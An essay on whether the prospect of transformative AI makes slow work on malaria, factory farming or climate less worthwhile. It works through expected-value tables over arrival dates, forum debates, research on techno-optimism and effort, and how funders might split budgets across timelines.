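In the examples so far, a slow project loses its value if AI arrives before the project has finished. Some people have a broader reason for giving up work outside AI. They expect advanced AI to do that work itself. A team of scientists might need 15 years to develop a highly effective malaria vaccine. Millions of AI researchers working day and night might need only months, and they might also invent cheap meat made without animals and clean energy that costs less than coal. If that is about to happen, a donor who funds the scientists is paying a lot for a vaccine that will soon cost almost nothing to develop.

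### Who makes this argument?

The 2025 forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (EA is short for effective altruism) asks why anyone who expects superintelligence would spend money on issues that will "likely all be solved by AI", assuming that the AI shares human values. One reader replied that even if AGI were certain to end all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them.

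The writer agreed and admitted mixing up two claims. If AI were sure to go well, giving to malaria charities would still make sense. But nobody knows whether it will, so the writer thought the money would do more good if it went towards making AI safe. This argument no longer implies that malaria work is wasted.

Public figures have made similar remarks, usually with conditions attached. Invezz's *Former Google CEO prioritises AI investments over climate goals* (2024) covered a speech Eric Schmidt gave at an AI summit that autumn. When asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy without missing its conservation targets, Schmidt answered, according to TechSpot, that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He was arguing against holding AI back to save energy,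 which doesn't imply that other climate work is pointless. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, noted that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI.

Schmidt's explanation also weakens his bet. If countries are missing their targets because they are badly organised, a better battery will be of limited help. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* blames the delay mainly on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will, since solar panels and wind turbines are already cheap.

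Elon Musk applied the argument to personal savings. In January 2026 he told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expected AI and robots to produce so much that everyone could have whatever they wanted. HousingWire also quoted his condition, "If any of the things that we said are true".

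A 45-year-old who takes this advice and plans to retire in 2046 could reach that year with neither savings nor abundance from AI. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gave at least a 10% chance that AI would not match top human experts until after 2050, which implies at least the same chance of this outcome. Someone who saves and turns out not to need the money loses much less.

Schrager (2026), an AI optimist with money in an index fund, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. Savings could even matter more if transformative AI arrives early. One participant in a forum discussion about charitable giving worried that AI might replace nearly all human labour, leaving people to live on the capital they already had.

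### What has to be true?

AI will make today's work on a problem pointless only if four things happen: it arrives soon, it is aligned, someone uses it on this problem, and no law, custom or powerful interest stops people from adopting the solution. If each of these has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 41%.

When people argue that AI will solve other problems anyway, it is easy to leave out the word "soon". The 2025 post is addressed to anyone who believes that superintelligence "will be created in the future", which includes people who expect it in 2028 and people who expect it in 2070. But the prospect of a cure in 2070 is no reason to stop treating malaria today. A funder who concludes that work on a problem is wasted because AI will solve it has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that AI won't arrive late.

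Alignment matters less to this calculation than one might expect. If misaligned AI kills everyone in 2030, a project that needed until 2037 is wasted, just as it would be if friendly AI had made it unnecessary. A biologist in their thirties argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that if superintelligence comes soon, by 2040 they will either be dead or live in a world where nobody needs much help. The biologist saw both possibilities as reasons to give generously to global health now. So a person can accept most of the argument and still put more money into fighting disease, provided the money helps people quickly.

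An aligned AI might also have other priorities. Another reader of the 2025 post asked whose interests it would be aligned with, since a technology company, a president and the public want different things. The post's writer answered that AI should be aligned with humanity as a whole, but agreed that it could end up serving a few people. Those people might not care about malaria.

### A programme that runs for 20 years

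Suppose a health programme does 10 units of good a year for 20 years, or until AI solves the problem. Without AI, it would do 200 units of good. If AI solves the problem after 4 years, the programme will have done 40, which is much less but still substantial.

The programme's expected value is higher. The table uses the same probabilities as for Projects A, B and C, with one typical year standing for each period:

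| AI solves the problem in | Probability | Good done by then | Probability × good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 28% | 20 | 5.6 |
| Year 5 | 35% | 50 | 17.5 |
| Year 9 | 13% | 90 | 11.7 |
| Year 20 or later | 24% | 200 | 48 |
| **Expected total** | | | **82.8** |

The programme is worth 82.8 units, about twice what a funder who planned on year 4 would expect. More than half of that, 48 units, comes from the 24% chance that AI arrives late.

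The table slightly overstates the programme's value, because some of that 24% falls between years 11 and 20. But at least 10% falls after 2050, and even if all the rest fell at the start of 2037, the programme would be worth 70.2 units. Forecasts have also moved earlier since March. If the chance of late arrival fell to 10% and the other chances rose in proportion, the total would be about 61 units, of which 20 would still come from late arrival.

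But the table assumes that AI solves the problem as soon as it arrives. If factories, clinical trials and distribution took another five years, the programme would have five more useful years in every case except the last and be worth 120.8 units.

The timing of the benefits matters as much as their size. A second programme might achieve nothing for ten years and then do 20 units of good a year for the next ten. Without AI, it would also be worth 200 units. With AI, it would be worth only 48, all from scenarios where AI arrives late, and a funder who assumes AI will arrive in year 4 would value it at zero.

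A bed net lasts three years, so if AI ended malaria after two, the net would already have provided two thirds of its protection. On the same probabilities, a net keeps about 91% of its value, compared with 41% for the 20-year programme. The argument that AI will solve malaria is therefore a better reason to doubt a 20-year research programme than to stop buying nets.

If AI arrives early, some help that works quickly can become more valuable. A child protected by a bed net in 2027 will still be alive when AI arrives and could benefit from what it brings. A forum writer suggested that paying for someone's HIV treatment might be too expensive if it had to continue for life, but worthwhile if a cure were a year away.

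### Three versions of the argument

In July 2025, researchers at Rethink Priorities examined the claim that AI makes work outside AI useless. They found three versions of it. The first is that aligned AI will solve the other problems. The second is that misaligned AI will destroy us, so nothing else matters. The third is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their resources until the situation is clearer.

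The researchers objected to the first version, arguing that its supporters need to explain how AI would solve a problem that people have failed to solve. They proposed asking what kinds of progress the problem requires, such as new inventions, lower costs, political and legal change, or cultural change. The more of these it requires, the less likely AI is to solve it alone. They were most confident in AI's ability to invent things and also expected it to lower costs, but they were much less sure that it would bring political or cultural change in the right direction.

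Invention may not be enough to solve a problem. For example, excellent HIV treatments already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The researchers cited an estimate that this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

They also suggested asking who else will have AI. Nobody is likely to profit from making malaria more resistant to drugs, so AI should mostly help doctors, though someone might use it to design a biological weapon. But meat companies will use AI to make factory farms more profitable, while other companies use it to develop meat substitutes. Where AI helps both sides, human campaigners may decide which side prevails.

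The researchers compared the version in which AI destroys us to nuclear war, which would also ruin most of what people are working on. Yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. The higher risk from AI is a strong reason to spend more on AI safety. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases.

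Waiting for AI has drawbacks too. Experts leave a field when its funding stops, so few may be left when their knowledge is needed. Some of what they learn now will also still be useful after transformative AI arrives. For instance, AI may completely change the best way to run an animal welfare campaign, but it probably won't change whether chickens can suffer. And if someone has no idea whether AI will help or hurt their cause, the two possibilities may cancel out, in which case their current plan is still the best one they have.

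The researchers recalled Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, civilisation in ruins or a single government ruling the world. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered. One failed prediction about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, and the researchers accepted that today's forecasters may be right even though Russell was wrong. But his prediction shows how a list of extreme outcomes can leave out a future in which earlier work keeps its value.

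### Would AI end factory farming?

Factory farming is the hardest test of these arguments, because a technical solution is easy to describe. AI could find a way to grow meat from cells at a fraction of today's price. In an August 2025 interview, Patel asked the animal welfare grantmaker Lewis Bollard whether he was just making conditions more tolerable for ten years "until AI solves this problem for us". According to the summary in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Bollard replied that better technology could make farming even more intensive, and that excellent substitutes would still face cultural and political barriers.

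The Rethink Priorities researchers first argued that building factories for cultivated meat would take years. A reader thought it might take only a couple, since AI could design a far more efficient process and newly rich investors could build many plants at once. One of the researchers conceded that construction was a weak point in their case, but still expected people's attitudes and the law to slow things down. Even so, the researcher wondered whether very cheap substitutes could change attitudes quickly.

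*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* roughly estimates an 80% chance that someone develops cultivated meat if transformative AI arrives and humans continue to exist much as they are. If that happens, it estimates a 40% chance that cultivated meat or another animal-free method comes to supply most meat. Together, these give a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The blogger it responds to put the second figure at 70%, which would make the overall chance 56%.

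The author's main reason is that AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too. Robots that run a cultivated meat plant could also run a chicken farm, and better biology would help breeders as well as cell scientists. If a rich person could buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25, the price difference would hardly matter and people would eat what they preferred. Only 13% of today's consumers say they would prefer cultivated meat. A reader pointed out that producers might prefer it anyway, because they would no longer have to deal with disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses.

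Matt Reardon disagrees. He thinks a civilisation able to settle other planets would find much better uses for land and energy than raising animals, and that only an obsession with tradition could keep factory farming going. Another reader gave the example of a mining company on Venus, which would send robots instead of making the planet habitable for human miners, and robots don't eat meat. The person who made the 32% estimate replied that people hold on to plenty of inefficient traditions.

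These views imply very different values for a long campaign. Suppose the 20-year programme were an animal welfare campaign that could continue as usual if AI arrived but didn't end factory farming. If AI had a 32% chance of ending factory farming, the campaign would be worth about 162 units. If the chance were 99%, which is roughly how sure a commenter thought Reardon was, it would be worth 84. Even someone who is 99% sure should therefore expect the campaign to do about 40% of the good it would do without AI.

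The same commenter, who works on animal welfare, said that people in that field mostly see a serious risk that factory farming will continue, while others in effective altruism tend to share Reardon's confidence. The commenter thought both groups might be biased. Animal advocates want their work to matter, but they also have more experience of how attached people are to meat. People outside the field may have thought harder about strange futures, or may be too sure that they will happen.

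Some people who expect AI to help still conclude that campaigners should wait. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) gives at least a 20% chance that transformative AI will show how to make clean meat within 15 years. The post argues that this wouldn't end factory farming but might make campaigns against it two to ten times as cost-effective. It therefore recommends that the movement invest its money and build its abilities now.

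With a 20% chance of that improvement and no change otherwise, a dollar saved would on average do 1.2 to 2.8 times as much good as a dollar spent today, before counting investment returns. At the low end, a modest chance that the movement misuses or never spends the money would cancel the gain. Saving does nothing for the animals alive in the meantime. But saving keeps money available if AI arrives late, so this form of waiting doesn't neglect the late years.

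### Undercut or outweighed?

The most common criticism of the Rethink Priorities analysis was that it addressed the wrong question. It examined whether AI would reduce the good done by other work, such as a malaria programme, rather than whether work on AI would do more good with the same money. One critic agreed that plenty of other work looks about as valuable as before, but thought AI work was almost always more important. If so, it hardly matters whether AI also makes the other work less valuable.

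The researchers replied that they had deliberately chosen a narrower question because comparing whole fields was too much for one article. They also doubted that work on AI is always the better choice, since AI can make other work more valuable. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon today mainly lacks the knowledge. If AI supplies it, controls on the ingredients become much more important. The critic thought such cases were rare, and that taking AI into account would seldom make a project that already looked excellent look much better.

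Another critic worried that people would use the analysis to justify small changes to what they were already doing. The critic wrote that it would be surprising if the best causes were much the same whether AI came soon or not. The researchers accepted that risk and said they had not tried to work out which causes would remain important if AI came soon.

A third reader made a more moderate claim that AI cuts the value of other work by 50% to 90%. Even if work on factory farming kept 30% of its value, the loss could justify moving a lot of money into AI. The researchers agreed that the chance that AI might solve a problem can greatly reduce a project's value, but they didn't want to replace one general rule with another. For some projects the loss would be small, and for others AI would raise the stakes.

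The 20-year programme loses 59% of its value, which is within the reader's range. Whether a funder should switch to AI work depends on how good the programme was before allowing for AI. Suppose the best AI project keeps its full value whenever AI arrives. The funder should stay with the health programme if, before allowing for AI, it did more than 2.4 times as much good per dollar as the AI project (200 divided by 82.8). A funder who assumes AI will arrive in year 4 would require five times as much (200 divided by 40). That funder would drop any programme between 2.4 and 5 times as good because they ignored the chance of late arrival.

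The assumption about the AI project is generous. The researchers pointed out that an unpredictable AI revolution could also make much of today's AI safety work obsolete.

A funder who thinks AI work outweighs everything else may not be neglecting the chance that AI arrives late, because preventing an AI catastrophe could be the best use of money whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2049. But this funder should also be willing to support AI projects that take 15 years. If they reject those too, the importance of AI can't fully explain their choices.

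Some people want every cause to plan for AI without moving everyone into AI safety. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a post from early 2025, asks whether health and animal projects are robust to AI transforming the world within 10 to 15 years, and says that those which aren't are unlikely to be the best use of resources. The question is sensible, but robustness is too strict a test, because Project B would fail it despite having the highest expected value of the three projects.

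A first-year university student made a similar point in reply. They put the chance of transformative AI at 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2060, and were willing to give up a quarter of their expected impact by planning for late arrival. They wanted other causes to take AI into account, but thought it "silly to cut out everything that happens after 2040". Their forecast is later than most in this field. On Kokotajlo's March curve, only 24% of the probability falls after January 2037, so the same plan would give up at least three quarters of its expected impact.

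Other replies suggested changing projects instead of dropping them. Someone working on climate change could put more effort into preparing for disasters in the next 20 years and less into cutting emissions. Someone working on pandemics might prioritize early warning systems over improvements to air filtration that would take decades to spread. These changes make sense for some of the money, but if everyone made them and AI didn't arrive until 2050, nobody would have worked on emissions or air filtration in the meantime.

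### Does faith in a technical fix make people do less?

Hearing that technology will solve a problem may also make people feel less need to act, even if they never decide that action is useless. Researchers have tested this mainly on climate change.

*Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four experiments that Rutjens ran with Meijers. In three of them, students in the Netherlands read one of two invented news articles. One said that science was advancing rapidly and already had answers to problems such as climate change. The other said that progress was real but often too slow for urgent problems. In an experiment with 41 students, those who read about rapid progress expressed weaker environmental attitudes, averaging 5.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.95 for those who read about slow progress.

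In another study, 84 students imagined running a polluting factory and decided how often to pay for its filters. Those who had read about rapid progress ran the filters 70% of the time, and the others 83%. The difference disappeared if students first recalled an event they had fully controlled. Rutjens and Meijers thought that people like to feel the world is under control, and that trust in science can provide this feeling in place of their own efforts.

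The experiments appeared in a journal as *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). They were small, and one result, on choosing organic food, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. No group read a neutral article, so it isn't clear whether good news about science made students do less for the environment or bad news made them do more.

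Larger studies of one technical fix, solar geoengineering, have mostly found no such effect. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, and many people fear that merely discussing it will weaken support for cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans. Some read about geoengineering, some about ordinary ways to cut emissions and some about an unrelated topic. They could then donate money they had earned in the experiment, click on climate petitions and say whether they supported a carbon tax.

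Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter much. The participants didn't know the study was about climate change, so they had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Of the earlier experiments that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo reviewed, one found less support for cutting emissions and two found more.

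*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people, which found little sign that this information raised or lowered support for an environmental charity. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* describes a group game in which players could cut emissions or use geoengineering, and found no evidence that having the geoengineering option made players cut emissions less.

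Covid vaccines are a closer match for AI, because people expected them to arrive soon and largely end the problem. In *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Willingness to Socially Distance*, Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that information about vaccines led people to expect a quicker return to normal life and made them less willing to keep their distance, follow hygiene guidelines and stay at home.

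This was arguably the wrong way to respond. If a vaccine is three months away, someone who avoids infection until then may avoid the worst of the disease for good, so caution is worth more than when no vaccine is coming. Donors who hear that AI will soon cure malaria could make the same mistake and give less when keeping a child alive for a few more years would do the most good.

The vaccine and geoengineering results could differ because of how certain and how close each fix seemed. Geoengineering was a risky proposal with no date, and the text in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment described its dangers as well as its benefits. If certainty and closeness explain the difference, "AI will solve this by 2030" would discourage people more than "AI might help with this one day". But the studies differed in many other ways, and none compared early and late dates for the same fix.

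Only one of these experiments concerned AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news raised optimism by about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies fell by about 4 points on a similar scale, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask whether participants still wanted to cut emissions in other ways, so the result is little evidence of whether participants would leave climate change to AI.

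Optimism about technology can also accompany support for more action. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026) describes a May 2024 survey of more than 1,500 Americans by two social scientists, Kulin and Rhodes. Most respondents expected innovation to play a central role in solving climate change, and those who did were more likely than others to support climate policies. Kulin and Rhodes suggest they may see public investment as the way to get the technology. A survey can't show that optimism caused the support, but a donor who believes AI will cure malaria could reason similarly and pay for the clinics that will have to deliver the cure.

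## When is it right to give late arrival less weight than its probability?

A funder who has accepted that transformative AI may arrive late, and thought through what that would mean, can still be right to spend almost nothing on preparing for it. This is so if the same money would do enough extra good in worlds where AI arrives early. A plan should weight each period by its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives in that period.

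On Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, AI had a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029 and a 24% chance of arriving after January 2037. Effort aimed at late arrival therefore beats effort aimed at early arrival only if its leverage is more than about 1.17 times as high (28/24).

The payoffs in the worked example already include leverage, since Project B's 100 units are what slow work achieves if AI arrives late. Suppose the funder now finds Project D, an emergency measure that yields 90 units if AI arrives before January 2029 and nothing otherwise. B yields 1.11 times as much as D when it works, but that isn't quite enough to make up for its lower chance of working. D's expected value is 25.2 units and B's is 24, so the funder should choose D.

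A funder who plans around the median year of 2030 would also reject B, but only because they value it at zero. If probability moved from the middle years to the late ones, the funder who chose D would switch to B once the chance of late arrival passed 25.2%. The median could still be 2030, so the other funder would have no reason to reconsider.

How much leverage late effort needs depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median has since moved to before the end of 2028. If he now gave a 50% chance of arrival before January 2029 and 10% after January 2037, late effort would need five times the leverage of early effort to be worth as much. Ord gave about a 20% chance of arrival within five years and just over 50% after January 2037, so on his forecast early effort needs at least 2.5 times the leverage of late effort to be worth more.

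### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* that forecasts should be wide, but that most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks early arrival offers more leverage, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. It is also more dangerous, and he expects most kinds of work to achieve more when the danger is greater. If AI arrives early, people can plan for a world much like today's, and he thinks they reason better about a concrete near future than a distant one.

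Greenblatt, the forecaster mentioned earlier, gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. That leaves half the probability for 2031 or later, so he isn't ignoring the later years. His conclusion depends on leverage and on the claim that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early.

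More danger increases a project's leverage only up to a point. Suppose a project improves the odds of a good outcome by 10%. A 50% chance of a good outcome then rises by 2.4 percentage points. A 90% chance rises by only 0.8 points, because little could go wrong anyway, and a 10% chance rises by 0.9 points, because the situation was nearly hopeless. So if early arrival means a 50% chance of a good outcome and late arrival a 90% chance, the project has about three times as much leverage if AI comes early. If early arrival means only a 10% chance, the project has nearly the same leverage in both cases.

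The claim about carry-over can matter even more. Suppose Project D yielded only 60 units if AI arrived early. It would be worth 16.8, below B's 24. But the later arrival dates have a combined probability of 72%, so if half of D's benefit also carried over to each of them, D would be worth 38.4. If only a sixth carried over, D would match B.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out a similar case for governments to prepare for early arrival. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have built technical expertise and ways of testing AI somewhat earlier than necessary, but both will still be useful.

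Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Hasty rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken far enough, the argument that one mistake would be worse than the other could justify almost any precaution.

Some work that assumes early arrival would be much less useful if transformative AI came late. Ord notes that other companies may lead AI by 2035, perhaps because a financial bubble has burst and ruined today's leaders. High unemployment may have changed what voters want from governments. A plan built around one company's current managers or one president's advisers would then be of little use. Ord also advises people who take late arrival seriously to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and to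 avoid statements that will discredit them if AI takes longer.

In a forum exchange soon after ChatGPT's release, one participant worried about high-risk plans that look good only to someone almost certain that AI will arrive early, and thought they would usually lose more if AI came late than they would gain if it came early. An AI governance researcher replied that funders in a hurry are often too cautious. A funder with plenty of time can wait two years for a better founder, but when time is short, a fairly good project now may be the best one available. Both could be right, because a mediocre project wastes some money if AI arrives late, while a reckless one could do lasting damage.

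### Does more time give people more leverage?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but argues that focusing on this overlooks what people could do with more time. It sets probabilities aside and compares leverage for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Only the last counts as late arrival by the worked example's definition.

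With more time, money can earn returns, researchers can train other researchers, and everyone can learn more about the problem. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, it would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large in 2045. But leverage wouldn't rise as fast, because governments and other donors would probably also have started work by then. The movement could also shrink or stop pursuing its aims.

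Forethought separates two ways of doing good. One is to make it less likely that AI takes over from humanity. The other is to improve the future that follows if it doesn't. The value of each is a product:

Preventing takeover = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Improving the future = improvement in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Because of the first product, the date matters even to someone who cares only about preventing takeover. Preventing AI takeover does less good if a dictator then takes control of the world. Each researcher therefore estimated four probabilities, all assuming no AI takeover: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have influence, and that they reflect and bargain well. Multiplying the four gives a rough value for the future, where 1 is about the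 best possible.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these estimates, the future is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. The researchers rated 2027 lower mainly because a sudden leap in AI could let a few people seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, such as China's, to have more influence by then. So cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

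The first researcher's figure for 2045 seems to contain an error. The four probabilities listed for that year are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, this researcher's 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, rather than 93% more.

The slip is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. In every row, one researcher's value is more than three times the other's. The first researcher calls several of the probabilities guesses that are hard to explain, and both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They are more confident that anyone comparing dates should consider how good the future would be without a takeover, as well as how much they could reduce the risk.

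The researchers' advice depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most influence over takeover risk if AI comes early, when skilled people will be scarce. The advice for funders is to plan for a date closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. If AI develops more slowly, funders may also have a period in which they can pay for AI systems to do research. For people trying to improve the future, the researchers tentatively recommend planning for about 2045. If AI arrives that late, humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover, though they can't tell whether the future would be easier or harder to improve.

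Greenblatt and Forethought therefore largely agree about experts who can work on takeover risk today. The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is also about improving the future. It is that much of the work should aim to do this, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain about both.

If Forethought is right, a funder who wants to prevent takeover should probably give late arrival less weight than its probability, because both the likely reduction in risk and the value of the future are lower if transformative AI arrives in 2045 than if it arrives in 2035. A funder who wants to improve the future should probably give late arrival more weight than its probability. A grantmaker who supports both kinds of work therefore has no reason to plan all of it around one date.

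### Can work for late arrival wait?

If AI arrives in 2045, people will have all of the 2030s to prepare, but any preparation for a 2028 arrival has to happen by 2028. A funder might therefore give late arrival its full weight and still spend nothing on it yet.

Suppose the funder postpones Project B, which takes 11 years, from January 2026 to January 2029, so that it finishes in January 2040 instead of January 2037. If 4 of the 24 percentage points for late arrival fall between those two finish dates, B is still worth 20 units, and starting now adds only 4 of B's 24 units. If the first three years' money could pay for something worth 10 units, like Project A, the funder should do that first. Waiting also saves money if AI arrives before 2029, because the funder never has to start B.

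Delay does more harm when a project grows by building on its own results. A research field that grows by 25% a year and starts three years late will be about half as large at every later date. If B's payoff halves too, the postponed version is worth 10 units and the delay loses 14, so the funder should start B now rather than the 10-unit project. If the opportunity is gone by 2029, perhaps because the founder took another job, the delay loses all 24.

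The field of AI governance, which studies how institutions should manage AI, took years to grow. About ten years ago, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, and didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. A government that first saw the need in 2026 could not have trained them within a year.

Careers and institutions have the same problem. Forethought gives the example of politicians who start in state or junior national offices and later reach more powerful ones. A donor who waits until 2036 to support them can't buy the ten years of experience they would have gained. An AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build, and would matter more if AI came late, because Chinese companies would be more likely to be leading.

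Postponing late-focused work also risks never doing it. In January 2029 the next three years may look just as urgent as the previous three did, and B will again seem able to wait. A funder who reasons this way every time will reach 2040 without having started. To avoid this, a funder who postpones a slow project could set a start date and reserve the money for it.

### Could AI finish the slow research?

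Some long projects may be useful even if AI arrives early. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that people should keep working on research that would take humans decades to make practical, because AI may be able to take it over. The AI could use an unfinished theory to see which problem to work on and what progress would look like. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an intelligent agent should reason and decide.

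One critic replied that early arrival would still make such research about ten times less useful. Even a tenth of the value is much better than the zero that the step function in the worked example assigns to early arrival. If B is a research project that yields 100 units when humans have time to finish it and 10 when AI has to take over, its expected value is 31.6 units instead of 24. The critic's other objections are harder to quantify. Time spent on theory could instead be spent making existing systems safer, and a mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction. Theorists also have a motive to believe that their work will still matter.

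Someone also has to get the AI to do the research. One commenter thought researchers would need to persuade the leaders of AI companies that their topic was worth pursuing. Another disagreed, saying that people outside the companies can already use leading models on whatever they like. A third replied that the companies own most of the computing power and may keep it for their own research once AI can automate that research. Researchers would also have to trust an AI to help solve alignment before they knew whether that AI was aligned.

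Some AI strategy researchers draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same prospect. They argue that people should postpone questions about the later stages of AI development, because AI will soon let them do perhaps 100 times as much strategic research, and work on those questions today would add very little to that. They would rather study decisions that people have to make before that help arrives.

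One reader accepted the argument but calculated that its force is limited. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do 100 times as much work on a question, work on it today loses about half its expected value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about nine tenths. At 50%, a researcher should therefore keep their best late-stage project if, before this discount, it is more than twice as good as their best alternative. The two sides disagreed about whether probabilities above 90% are often reasonable. The reader doubted that they are, because outsiders might lack access to the AI or need the answers sooner than expected.

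Nesov's case is strongest for research where a little human progress would help people direct the AI or check its results. It is weaker for questions that a capable AI could answer just as well from scratch. It does little to justify a government career or a mass movement, because an AI can't take over either one half-finished and complete it in a few months.

### Dividing the work between people

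Ord accepts much of the case for work focused on early arrival. He agrees that it is more concrete and more neglected, and that society will be least prepared if AI comes soon. In *Broad Timelines* he recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability, as a hedge. But he objects when everybody bets on early arrival.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that in each period the first money does the most good, and that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount. The total good is then

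p₁L₁ log x₁ + p₂L₂ log x₂ + p₃L₃ log x₃,

where p is a period's probability, L its leverage and x the money spent on it. The next dollar spent on a period does good in proportion to pL/x. In the best split these amounts are equal, since otherwise moving a dollar from one period to another would help. Each period's share of the money should therefore be proportional to its probability times its leverage.

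The table applies this rule to Kokotajlo's March curve, with made-up leverage that is three times as high for early arrival as for late.

| AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 3 | 0.84 | 41% |
| January 2029 to January 2037 | 48% | 2 | 0.96 | 47% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 1 | 0.24 | 12% |

Late arrival gets half the share of the budget that its probability alone would give it. It gets a share only because each extra dollar spent on a period helps less than the last. Otherwise, the whole budget would go to the middle period, where probability times leverage is highest. The model assumes that each dollar helps in only one period, so it would need changing for work that helps in more than one.

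These shares describe all funders' combined spending, not each funder's own. A new funder should therefore spend nothing on late arrival if other funders already spend 30% on it, but should fund late arrival first if they spend only 2%. Greenblatt and Ord may both be right, with the world as a whole neglecting early arrival and the AI safety community neglecting late arrival. To check, someone would have to add up the spending, and nobody has published such a count.

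Individuals don't need to split their own effort across periods, because Ord advises them to specialise while the community covers each period. The slow projects he thinks worthwhile in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* include international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods, and institutions for a world where little work is left for people.

The governance researcher in the earlier exchange made a similar division. They thought planning for the whole distribution of arrival dates was too demanding for one person, or even one organisation, and that it was better to choose a year and aim to have solved one's own part of the problem by then. They thought large funders should keep the full distribution in mind. The researcher expected transformative AI fairly soon but still wanted funders to support AI safety in China, which would be useful mainly if AI came late.

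This arrangement is vulnerable because it relies on somebody noticing the gaps, particularly when many people defer to the same forecaster. Todd's advice to plan for different scenarios at different career stages would spread people out somewhat, but he didn't assign anyone in particular to the scenario in which progress stalls for decades. A large funder could fill that gap by setting aside a share of its budget for late arrival and asking for proposals.

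### Deciding in advance when to change course

When 80,000 Hours announced its shift towards AGI, one reader suggested that it commit in advance to conditions for reversing the shift. For example, it could promise to return to a broader range of problems if annual investment in AI fell below a certain amount, or if models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030. The reader left the amount and the benchmark blank. They thought 80,000 Hours was already considering something similar, but wanted the conditions to be specific and public. This would reassure people working on other problems that a temporary emergency would not permanently reshape the movement.

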